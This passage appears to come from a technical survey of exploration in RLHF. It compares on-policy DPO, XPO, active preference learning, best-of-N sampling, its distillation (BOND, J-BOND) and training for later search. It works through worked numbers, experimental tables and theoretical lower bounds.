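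Repeated training can also move the policy further than intended. REBEL, another on-policy method, measures each round's KL penalty from the previous round's policy. If every round reached its optimum, K rounds would have the same effect as dividing β by K. In the earlier toy case with β = 0.2, the right response would have a probability of 6.9 per cent after one round and 92 per cent after two. Kim and colleagues predicted that REBEL would eventually deteriorate for this reason, and its win rate fell from 43.8 per cent in round three to 42.9 per cent in round five. A drop that small is weak evidence, but the algebra is a good reason to measure the penalty from the original model.

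### Why passive exploration can fail

On-policy DPO explores only passively. Xie and colleagues study online DPO, a version that adds one labelled pair per round and refits the policy to all the pairs so far. For a winning response y₊ and a losing response y₋, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)] )

Each β log(π/π_ref) term represents a reward, as in the derivation of DPO, so the loss is small when the preferred response has a much higher value than the rejected one.

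Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives the better one, B, with probability 1/2,000. In nearly every round, online DPO draws A twice. Comparing A with itself provides no information, and the loss is log 2 for every policy, so the comparison doesn't move the policy towards B. Online DPO first draws B after about 1,000 rounds on average. Halving the reference model's probability for B would double that number, which is why the number of labels needed can grow with the coverage coefficient.

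Xie and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two responses and β below about 0.087. For some reference models, there is a constant probability that every policy from the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective. The number of rounds is only 6 at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. According to Kim and colleagues, standard implementations use values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the bound is large only near the bottom of the usual range.

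The example is also unusually hard, because the learner gets no information about where to look until it reaches B. With a real prompt, partly good responses may lead a passive learner towards better ones. The result shows that passive exploration can fail badly, but not how often it does in practice.

### Optimism in the loss

Exploratory preference optimization, or XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference model. Xie and colleagues also add a bonus term to the loss:

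XPO loss = DPO loss on all labelled pairs + α · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ)

Here ỹᵢ is the response drawn from the reference model in round i, and the positive number α sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimises the total, so the new term lowers the probability of responses the reference model usually gives. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses become more likely.

In the example, the first pairs probably contain only A. The DPO part of the loss is then flat, and the bonus shifts as much probability from A to B as the class of policies allows. In the next round, the policy is likely to produce B and the reference model is likely to produce A, so the rater gets a useful comparison. If B is better, XPO may reveal this within a few rounds instead of 1,000. If B is worse, the comparisons it loses will increase the DPO loss of any policy that favours it, and the probability will move back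 to A.

The bonus is a form of optimism. For the tilted distribution, every response satisfies

β log Z(x) = r(x,y) − β log[π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The left side is the best achievable value of the penalised objective on that prompt. Any candidate policy can be treated as the tilted distribution for some reward. Lowering the policy's probability for the reference samples then raises the right side, and so raises the value that the policy implies. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the loss therefore favours one that implies a high achievable value.

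XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which measures how well a single distribution could cover every policy in the class. Coverability is the largest ratio between any policy's probability for a response and the distribution's, using the distribution that makes this largest ratio as small as possible. In the example, coverability is at most 2 even though the reference model's coverage coefficient can be close to 2,000, because the distribution can give A and B probability 1/2 each. The number of labels grows in proportion to coverability and to 1/ε².

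For linear softmax policies with d features, Foster and colleagues give the corresponding bound on reward queries as

reward queries ≈ d² · log(1/δ) / ε²

The formula contains neither the coverage coefficient nor β. If we ignore constants and the factor for δ, it gives 40,000 queries for d = 10 and ε = 0.05. The formula for SpannerSampling gives the same number at β = 0.05 but a million at β = 0.01. If we consider only the number of labels needed, the case for exploring through training is at least as strong as the case for search, and may be stronger when the desired policy is far from the reference model.

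That comparison assumes numerical rewards. The original theorem for XPO concerns pairwise preferences, and its error bound contains a factor of exp(2R_max), which means the bound on the number of labels needed contains a factor of exp(4R_max). The latter factor is about 55 when the largest reward is 1 and about 485 million when it is 5. The theorem also requires the class of policies to contain the best one and limits how far any policy's probabilities can depart from the reference model's.

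The most serious difficulty is computational. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the minimum of the loss, but the bonus makes the loss non-convex even for linear softmax policies, so gradient descent may settle on a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect minimisation to get harder as β shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most. No one knows a polynomial-time method for minimising the loss, and Foster and colleagues prove a more general hardness result for exploration of this kind, discussed in a later section.

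Kim and colleagues avoid the non-convex term by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen so that the features of its responses vary as usefully as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on coverage. But constructing the fixed distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for a language model.

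### How much the bonus helps in practice

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using three rounds with a large batch of pairs in each. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, later ran their own comparison on two models. The table shows win rates in both sets of experiments:

| Test | DPO without a bonus | XPO |
|---|---|---|
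| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3 (Xie and colleagues) | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3 (Xie and colleagues) | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 (Li and colleagues) | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral (Li and colleagues) | 78.4% | 79.7% |

Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on their two chat benchmarks can differ by 3 or 4 points between runs with different random seeds. Both of their gains are smaller than that, and XPO did slightly worse than plain DPO in one of the later comparisons. These experiments do not establish that the bonus helps on ordinary chat prompts.

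Li and colleagues also object to the theory behind such bonuses. A common formulation gives a bonus to reward models that imply a high achievable value. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response can secure this bonus without changing the model's predicted comparisons or the resulting policy. Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, the bonus leaves the set of learned policies unchanged. However, they count the term XPO actually uses among those that do favour rarely sampled responses, so their proof is not an argument against running XPO.

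Li and colleagues' own bonuses, which take several mathematical forms, also penalise responses that are already likely under the policy. On chat, the best of these bonuses beat plain DPO by 1.9 points with Llama 3 and 2.6 with Mistral. The advantage was larger on difficult mathematics. For that test, they removed about 5,000 training problems that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. Averaged over three benchmarks, pass@16 (the chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts) was 56.9 per cent for DPO and between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent with the bonuses.

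This fits the theory's prediction that exploration matters most when good responses are rare. But each training pair needed one correct and one incorrect answer, so a problem could contribute pairs only if at least one sampled answer was correct. The experiment therefore tests answers that are uncommon under the starting model, and does not show that a bonus can find answers that model would almost never give.

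### Comparisons that say little about what matters

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, raise the different objection that an algorithm can be optimistic about the right responses and still learn little if it compares them with the wrong alternatives. This is because a preference label gives information about the difference between two rewards.

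Their clearest example concerns VPO, a close relative of XPO that draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose there are three responses. A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, and the reference model produces each with probability 1/3. VPO measures uncertainty relative to a fixed comparison policy, which here mostly produces A.

With probability 4/9, the first pair contains no A. The label then compares only B and C, so both might still be far better than A. The optimistic estimate gives at least one of them the highest permitted reward and gives A the lowest. The new policy almost never produces A, so the next comparison is again very likely to be between B and C, which leaves the important uncertainty about A unresolved.

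Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16 per cent, VPO stays at least ½ below the best objective value for ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the highest permitted reward. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds. The optimistic update itself makes the best response rare. Poor coverage is not the cause, since five in nine pairs drawn from the reference model would contain A.

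XPO avoids this problem by drawing one response from the reference model, but Li and Yan give a second example in which that sampling rule fails. The reference model nearly always gives a very bad response. Two rare responses are much better, and one has a reward 2 higher than the other. XPO keeps comparing these good responses with the bad one. The good responses nearly always win, so the labels do not show which of the two is better, and the policy gives them equal probability.

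The lower bound for this case is weaker. If the reference model gives each good response with probability 1/κ, then with probability at least 1/64 the policy stays at least 0.01 below the best value for the smaller of κ and ½ · exp(r_max) rounds. When κ is 10,000, this is 10,000 rounds for r_max = 10 but only 74 for r_max = 5. The bound is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which also gets exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows. The example is a real concern when some responses are almost certain to beat others, but a minor one when rewards are close together.

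The remedy is to compare each policy with its predecessor. The algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy, and it measures optimism relative to the latest policy instead of a fixed one. As the policy improves, so do the responses it is compared against, which keeps the comparisons informative.

Li and Yan measure success by cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds. Their bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1. It depends only polynomially on the range of rewards, which is a notable improvement because Xie and colleagues had called exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

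But the bound holds only for a multi-armed bandit, meaning a fixed list of responses with no prompts and no features that would let the learner generalise from one response to another. The bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses. The result supports the sampling rule in principle, but doesn't give a useful estimate of how many labels a language model would need.

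Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about choosing which pairs to label from a fixed dataset. Suppose the reward difference between two responses lies between 1 and 5 for one pair, and between −0.5 and 0.5 for another. The first range is wider, but it is entirely positive, so the better response is already known. Labeling the second pair is therefore more useful for predicting which response people prefer.

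Thompson sampling explores without a bonus. In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) draw a value function at random from those that remain plausible given the data, and follow the policy that is best under it. The method tries uncertain responses because some of the plausible functions rate them highly. It compares a response from a new policy with one from an older policy, and its cumulative regret grows as √T. The work is theoretical, and sampling exactly from the plausible value functions would be very difficult for a large neural network.

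### A tenfold saving with simulated raters

The strongest experimental evidence for exploring during training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional method that used 200,000. By their account, earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

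The experiments started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. A reward model, based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. It scored both responses in each pair, and the winner was sampled from the Bradley–Terry model using those scores. The prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, with 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

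The algorithm repeats these steps for batches of 64 prompts:

1. Draw sixteen responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, use 100 reward estimates to predict the chance that one response beats the other.
3. Ask the simulated rater about the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. Update the reward estimates, and then use the main estimate to update the policy.

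The 100 estimates come from small networks that share the reward model's internal representation of the text. Each estimate combines the main estimate with the outputs of a fixed random network and a trainable one. The networks start with different random weights and train on the same labels, so their estimates tend to be similar for familiar kinds of response and differ for unfamiliar ones. They add less than 5 per cent to the number of parameters.

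One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two would teach the model almost nothing about sentiment.

Measuring disagreement in probabilities also helps with the problem that Li and Yan describe. If estimates of the reward difference for one pair range from 5 to 9, the predicted chance of winning is always above 99 per cent, and its variance is tiny. If the estimates for another pair range from −0.5 to 0.5, the chance ranges from 38 to 62 per cent. The algorithm would choose the second pair, although the estimates disagree less about its reward difference.

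To update the policy, the algorithm changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to p − ½, where p is that response's predicted chance of beating the other response in the pair. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a moving average of its recent weights. Earlier online algorithms of this type improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse final results. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by adding a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to each p − ½.

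A plausible explanation is that the original signals for the two responses in a pair cancel exactly. If one is +0.3, the other is −0.3, so the update lowers the probability of one of the policy's own responses as strongly as it raises the other's, and the lost probability can go to responses that no one has checked. The nudge makes the sum of the two signals slightly positive, which favours responses the policy already produces.

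The conventional method collected all its labels on responses from the original model, fitted a reward model, and then trained the policy. It differs from the exploring algorithm in several ways, including when it collects data, how it updates the policy and which pairs it labels, so choosing pairs by disagreement accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy on comparisons without a reward model, as online DPO does, and found the results uncompetitive. This is evidence against the simplest training methods, but the researchers developed all their algorithms by trial and error, and others might tune the methods without a reward model better.

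Saving labels takes extra computation. The algorithm draws 16 responses to each labelled prompt and 16 more to another prompt for the policy update, or 32 samples per label. For 20,000 labels, it draws about 640,000 samples, far fewer than the trillions in the worst-case bound for SpannerSampling.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving in labels, with the exploring algorithm needing a million to match what the conventional method achieves with a billion. They extrapolated from curves fitted to the measured win rates, and no one has run either experiment. The conventional method's curve would have to hold up to 5,000 times as many labels as the researchers used. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the conventional method would have to need roughly 4.5 times as many labels to keep up each time the exploring algorithm's labels double.

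A more immediate limitation of the tenfold result is that the same simulator provided the training labels and judged the final models. If the policy learned to exploit an error in the simulator, the reported win rate would go up. Real raters also tire, disagree and change their standards, so some pairs that look informative may only be hard to judge. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy to make its preferences realistically complex, but they did not test the method with people. They also say that they do not give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

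## The case for combining search with training

Search and training can also improve each other. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) describes a cycle in which search finds high-quality answers, training stores them in the weights, and the improved model searches more effectively.

Combining search with training is plausible because both appear to target nearly the same distribution of responses. A model trained to imitate its own best-of-N output should therefore behave about as it would after reinforcement learning.

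### From best-of-N to the tilted distribution

The connection is clearest in soft best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference model and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The samples already occur in proportion to their reference probabilities, and the random choice supplies the exponential factor in the tilted distribution. Jiao and colleagues prove that the output approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. The procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N when β is close to zero and a single draw when β is very large.

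*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the speed of this approach. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the output of soft best-of-N is at most

sinh²(1/(2β)) / N

where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. Doubling N halves the bound, and no faster rate is possible in general. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 3 samples at β = 1, about 370 at β = 0.2, about 55,000 at β = 0.1 and 1.2 billion at β = 0.05.

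A particular prompt can need fewer samples. In the earlier toy case, where one response in 2,000 is right, a sharper version of the bound gives about 16,000 samples at β = 0.1. For the same case, a second bound, on the reward itself, guarantees half the tilted distribution's average reward with about 1,800 samples, roughly the coverage coefficient, and 90 per cent of that average with about 16,500.

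When repeated samples are very unlikely, ordinary best-of-N also samples exactly from a tilted distribution. Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N then multiplies the reference probability of y by N · F(y)^(N−1). This equals N · exp((N−1) · log F(y)), so the reward is log F(y) and β = 1/(N−1). Best-of-4 corresponds to β = 1/3 and best-of-64 to β = 1/63.

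The reward in this equivalence depends only on how a response ranks, and ignoring the size of the differences can lower the average reward achieved at a given divergence from the reference model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three responses, which have reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the middle response half the time, and its average reward is 0.24. The tilted distribution with the same divergence has an average reward of 0.32, because it gives more probability to the response that is much better than the others.

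*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows when the two distributions coincide exactly. For a single-unit response with no tied rewards, they coincide only if the probability of a reward at or below a given level falls exponentially as that level drops below the maximum. The paper also proves that the two distributions become close for long responses if the reward is a sum of local scores, even when each token depends on the ones before it.

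However, the long-response result requires N to grow exponentially with length. If the permitted divergence is 0.1 per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 samples and a 1,000-token response needs about 10⁴³. Also, the theorem shows only that the divergence per token goes to zero, so the total over a whole response could still be large. The rank-based equivalence is the better reason to expect best-of-N to resemble a trained policy at ordinary values of N.

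### How far best-of-N moves from the reference model

Researchers often compare alignment methods by the reward they achieve at a given KL divergence from the reference model. For best-of-N, many papers calculate this divergence as

log N − (N−1)/N

using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper bound, not the exact value. They also show that best-of-N can beat a single reference response at most N/(N+1) of the time, as judged by the score used for selection.

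| N | Upper bound on divergence | Upper bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Going from 64 samples to 1,024 takes sixteen times as much compute and can raise the limit on the win rate by only 1.4 percentage points. The extra samples can still be worthwhile if the best responses are much better than the good ones, because a win rate doesn't measure how much better one response is than another.

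The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when the model has few possible answers. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability and yes scores higher. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is, because search can at most return yes every time. In the toy case, the divergence at N = 1,024 is about 2.4, less than half the value the formula gives.

For long texts, the formula is usually accurate. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. If N = 64 and no response has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most about 0.008. Comparisons that use the formula are therefore reasonable for essays. They are unfair to best-of-N on multiple-choice questions, because there the formula exaggerates how far search has moved from the reference model.

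### Putting the search into the weights

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the output of another model or procedure. The simplest way to distil best-of-N is to run it on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning outputs. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta did this for Llama 2. For the tilted distribution, Jiao and colleagues suggest a variant that keeps all the samples and weights each one by exp(r/β) during fine-tuning.

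Fine-tuning on winners minimises the forward KL divergence, the divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the student. It penalises the student for giving low probability to any response the search returns. The backward divergence, of the student from the best-of-N distribution, penalises the student for producing responses that the search would rarely return. Sessa and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence.

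These choices matter when the student can't represent the target. For example, the search might return "good morning" half the time and "guten Tag" the other half, while the student must choose each word without seeing the other. Minimising the forward divergence lowers quality, because the student picks the English or German word with equal probability in each position, and half its greetings come out as "good Tag" or "guten morning". Minimising the backward divergence makes the student always give the same proper greeting, so it loses variety.

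A real language model conditions on the words it has already written, so it would handle this case, but a later section discusses targets that such models can't represent. A more ordinary loss is that the student has to predict which response would score highest, whereas best-of-N scores actual candidates for the prompt at hand. If a proof checker picks out the one valid proof in 64, a student can learn what valid proofs tend to look like, but its proof of a new theorem isn't checked.

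The backward part of BOND's objective needs an estimate of F(y), which Sessa and colleagues get by scoring a few reference responses to the same prompt. Small errors in this estimate become serious when N is large. If a response beats 97 per cent of the others but the estimate is 100 per cent, the weight at N = 64 is nearly seven times too high, because 0.97^63 is about 0.15.

Their solution is to distil a small search repeatedly. Best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. The practical algorithm, J-BOND, does the following for each prompt:

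1. Draw one response from the current policy and two from an anchor, which is a moving average of the policy's recent weights.
2. Raise the probability of the better anchor response.
3. Give the policy's own response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the policy with that reward and a penalty for moving away from the anchor, and then update the anchor.

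The log 16 in step 3 makes the average reward correct for a response of median quality. Such a response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log ½, which is the value of log F at the median.

On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, J-BOND achieved a higher reward for a given divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. The comparison used the reward model whose scores both methods were optimising, so it shows that J-BOND optimises efficiently but not that people would prefer its answers. Google also used J-BOND to fine-tune the released Gemma 1.1 models.

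Two other methods have the same aim. According to Sessa and colleagues, variational best-of-N minimises only the backward divergence, while BoNBoN combines fine-tuning on the best responses with preference training on pairs of best and worst responses.

### Training a model for later search

Distillation is meant to make search unnecessary. If the developer intends to search anyway, the best model may not be the one that does best on a single draw. Suppose that one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 10 per cent of the time. On a single draw, the first solves five times as many problems on average. With 64 draws per problem and a reliable checker, the first still solves half the problems, while the second solves about 99.9 per cent.

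*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward to train a model for use with search. The training objective is the chance that a search with the trained model beats the same search with the original model, minus the usual KL penalty. The paper proves that for any search procedure, the ordinary training objective gives the best policy if the reward is transformed in the right way. The exact transformation is impractical to compute because it depends on the policy it produces.

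Their practical method first replaces each score with its rank among 100 reference responses to the same prompt, scaled to a number u between 0 and 1. It then applies a fixed function to u and trains with PPO. In simulations on simple distributions, exp(10u) worked nearly as well for best-of-4 as the best function they found.

This function has almost the opposite effect to the log F reward in BOND. With log F, moving a response from the 10th percentile to the 90th raises the reward about 21 times as much as moving it from the 90th to the top. With exp(10u), the top tenth of responses accounts for 63 per cent of the range of rewards. A model whose output will go through best-of-4 can produce some bad responses, because the search will discard them, whereas a model that answers once should avoid them.

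Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM-2 models. Under best-of-4, its win rate was up to 3 per cent higher on helpfulness and up to 8 per cent higher on summarisation than that of the best existing method they considered, from a group including BOND and BoNBoN. They also trained a model against attackers who sample repeatedly and use the most harmful response. This training used −exp(−10u), which rewards improving the worst responses, and the win rate for the worst of four samples rose by up to 5 per cent. The usual benefit to people could be smaller, because these are the largest gaps they found and the judge was another model that agreed with human preferences only about 77 per cent of the time.

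*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) optimises max@k, the expected highest reward among k responses. In its programming tasks, the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. Each response's credit depends on the best score in every group of k samples that includes it. Suppose four programs score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Ordinary training subtracts the average of 0.375, so the program that scored 0.5 gets a signal of 0.125. Under max@2, its signal is zero, because it would not raise the best score in a search that also drew the perfect program.

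Modern training often makes several updates from one batch of samples, by which time the policy has changed. Correcting for this exactly would require a product of k probability ratios for every group, so Bagirov and colleagues use an approximation that works when the ratios are close to 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 2,490 problems and tested it on five benchmarks, including these three:

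| Benchmark | Original, max@128 | Best rival method, max@128 | Their method, max@128 | Original, max@1 | Their method, max@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.8% | 59.3% | 61.6% | 26.6% | 33.8% |
| MBPP | 61.9% | 67.3% | 71.0% | 7.0% | 14.6% |

The table compares the method with others that train for best-of-N. Its largest advantage on any benchmark was 3.7 points, on MBPP. It also improved single answers, so training for search need not make them worse. But on CodeContests, it gained less than one point over the original model in a search with 128 samples, and ordinary reinforcement learning was more competitive than the table suggests. After four passes through the training data, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 62.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench with 128 samples. Bagirov and colleagues trained their own model for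 only one pass, so the comparison is not fair, but it suggests that longer training may provide some of the same benefit.

Compute Aligned Training applies a similar idea to several kinds of search and also works for ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply each example's usual update by a weight that reflects how much a small improvement would help the search. For a correct answer that the model gives with probability p, and a search that succeeds if any of N samples is correct, the weight is

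N · p · (1−p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1−p)^N)

At N = 64, a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time keeps 72 per cent of its usual weight. A problem it solves 10 per cent of the time keeps less than 1 per cent, because 64 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. With the weights for N = 64, pass@64 rose from 59.8 to 67.6 per cent, while pass@1 fell from 15.8 to 13.5 per cent. The gain is about three and a half times the standard error of either result. The drop is small enough to be chance, though pass@1 also fell steadily as they trained for larger N. The new model was behind at four samples and ahead at eight, so it is a worse choice for a developer who plans to draw only a few.

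The reweighting adds almost no computation to training, and it can also reduce the number of samples that search needs. A version trained for 16 draws solved 59.8 per cent of the problems with 32 samples, while the ordinary model needed 64 to reach the same rate.

But a gain in pass@64 helps only if someone can identify the correct answer among the 64. Without a checker, one can instead return the most common answer. Training the model for this kind of vote raised accuracy with 64 samples from 23.9 to at most 26.2 per cent, with standard errors of about 2 points. The case for training a model for later search is therefore strong for programs and formal proofs, and much weaker for questions whose answers are hard to check.

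### When training pays for itself

The simplest argument for distillation is that it reduces the compute needed for each answer. Suppose that training takes as much compute as drawing 10 million samples. That is a plausible order of magnitude, since Ziegler and colleagues drew about 2 million samples to train their summarisation model and also needed compute for the weight updates. If the trained model needs one sample per answer and search needs 64, training saves 63 samples per answer. The savings match the compute used for training after about 159,000 answers (10 million divided by 63).

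A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, while a tool for a small group of specialists might never do so. The figure also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Samples saved per answer | Answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 159,000 |
| Scoring a response costs as much as drawing it | 127 | 79,000 |
| The trained model still needs best-of-8 to match the search | 56 | 179,000 |
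| A better sampler needs 30 per cent fewer samples | 43.8 | 228,000 |
| A better sampler needs a seventh of the samples | 8.1 | 1.2 million |
| Only one prompt in ten needs search | 6.3 | 1.6 million |

Using search only for hard prompts makes the largest difference in the table, but it requires a way to tell which prompts are hard. Changes to the reward can matter even more. If the developer revises the reward every 50,000 answers, search uses about 3.2 million extra samples between revisions, while retraining takes 10 million each time. Search can also use the new reward immediately.

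The trained model may also give worse answers than the search, even with a few extra samples. Then there is no break-even point at equal quality, and the developer has to decide how much the search's better answers are worth.

Researchers are actively working on samplers that need less compute. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that rejects bad candidates during generation rather than at the end. It uses a value function trained to predict how good an unfinished response will be once complete. At each step, the sampler proposes a continuation and compares its predicted value with a learned baseline for that point in the response. It keeps continuations above the baseline and usually rejects those far below it. Exact rejection sampling discards far more proposals because it compares each one with the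 highest value possible anywhere.

In a two-dimensional toy problem where about one draw in 1,000 earned a reward, the method achieved a similar result to best-of-N with about a seventh as many queries to the model. In another test, LLaDA-8B, a language model that gradually fills in masked text, had to write a story whose three sentences began with A, B and C. The method earned an average reward of 0.917 using the equivalent of 1.59 ordinary samples, compared with 0.893 for best-of-2.

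Those results support the 30 per cent row in the table better than the row for a seventh, but even 30 per cent is a guess for a search with 64 samples. Madhow and colleagues tested only diffusion models, which produce an output by refining it repeatedly, although their theory also covers models that write one token at a time. Their sampler must also be trained, and counting that training would lower the break-even number because training the policy would start at a smaller disadvantage.

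### The search's mistakes also enter the weights

Distillation does not separate good responses from ones that the scorer overrates. Suppose that 1 per cent of the reference model's responses contain a flaw that makes the scorer rank them above all unflawed responses. Best-of-4 returns a flawed response 4 per cent of the time, and best-of-64 does so 47 per cent of the time. A student that perfectly imitates best-of-64 gives flawed responses 47 per cent of the time on a single draw. If the developer runs best-of-4 on the student, the rate rises to 92 per cent.

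Repeating a small search has the same effect more gradually. Six perfect rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-64, even though no single round looks aggressive. Sessa and colleagues present J-BOND's ability to keep raising the reward without a fixed limit on the divergence as an advantage, but someone then has to decide when to stop.

Mistakes in the weights are also harder to undo. If a developer finds the flaw in a search system, correcting the scorer improves the next answer, whereas a distilled model needs more training. A later section considers how long these learned mistakes last and whether training exploits a scorer more than search does at the same divergence.

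In distillation, the winning responses exist before training begins, so people or a second scorer can inspect a sample and remove the flawed ones, which live search does not allow. This works best with a single round of training on a fixed set of winners, because methods such as J-BOND generate new responses throughout training. The objection is much weaker when a reliable proof checker is available.

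The risk of favouring a scorer's errors is greater when a model is trained for later search with a learned reward model. A reward such as exp(10u) concentrates training on the highest-scoring responses, and the search then selects from the top again. If the scorer's worst errors are among those responses, both stages favour them. The InfAlign experiments may not have revealed such errors, because the judge was a larger model from the same family as the reward model and could have made the same mistakes.

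## How far the reference model limits both approaches

Search can return only responses that the reference model produces, and training uses only responses that some policy has sampled. Both should therefore work poorly when the reference model almost never gives a good response. It is an open question whether a good enough algorithm could guide sampling towards such a response instead of sampling until one appears by chance.

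Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm in their framework can do this efficiently. Their result covers training as well as search, because the learner can sample from any linear softmax policy.

### A hidden good response

The proof uses a problem where one good response is hidden among a huge number of useless ones. In a simplified version, there is a single prompt, the good response y* has reward 1, and all other responses have reward 0 and features close to zero. The features of y* form a unit vector θ* in d dimensions. The learner sees a response's features only after sampling it, so at the start θ* could point in any direction.

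A policy with weights θ multiplies the reference probability of y* by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β), before normalisation. If θ also has length 1, ⟨θ, θ*⟩ measures how well the two arrows line up, from −1 to 1. Suppose β is 0.05 and the reference model gives y* once in 485 million draws:

| Alignment of θ with θ* | Probability of the good response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 485 million |
| 0.03 | 1 in 266 million |
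| 0.5 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.95 | 27% |
| 1 | 50% |

With 1,000 features, a random direction typically has an alignment of about 0.03, so training towards it makes the good response less than twice as likely. Scores for useless responses don't help the learner find a better direction, because they are 0 wherever θ* points. That leaves only brute force:

- Try one direction after another. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features.
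- Draw from the reference model until y* appears, which takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient.
- Go through the possible responses and score them directly. The learner must then score at least an eighth of them.

Theorem 2.1 makes this precise. Unless the algorithm scores an eighth of all responses, the number of samples it needs is at least a constant times the smallest of

exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)) and C

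where C is the largest coverage coefficient that the algorithm has to handle. The number of labels XPO needs does not depend on coverage, so the theorem implies that its computation must. XPO's bonus worked quickly in the earlier example because that prompt had only two responses. With trillions of responses, the bonus could spread probability over trillions of useless alternatives.

The bound is less restrictive at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features, the smaller of the two exponentials peaks at about 3,000, when β = 1/16, and is 167 at β = 0.05. The theorem therefore shows that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage in general, but it doesn't rule out a fairly efficient search for a model of that size. Real prompts also tend to provide more information than the construction does. A learner can use a proof that fails at the last step to decide where to look next, whereas a useless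 response in the construction provides no information about y*.

### Exploring one step at a time

Language models generate one token at a time, which can make a rare response much easier to find. Suppose a good response has 20 tokens, and at each position the reference model picks the correct token half the time, while the target policy always picks it. No token is more than twice as likely under the target policy as under the reference model, so the token-level coverage coefficient is 2. The whole response is 2²⁰ times as likely, so the sequence-level coefficient is about a million.

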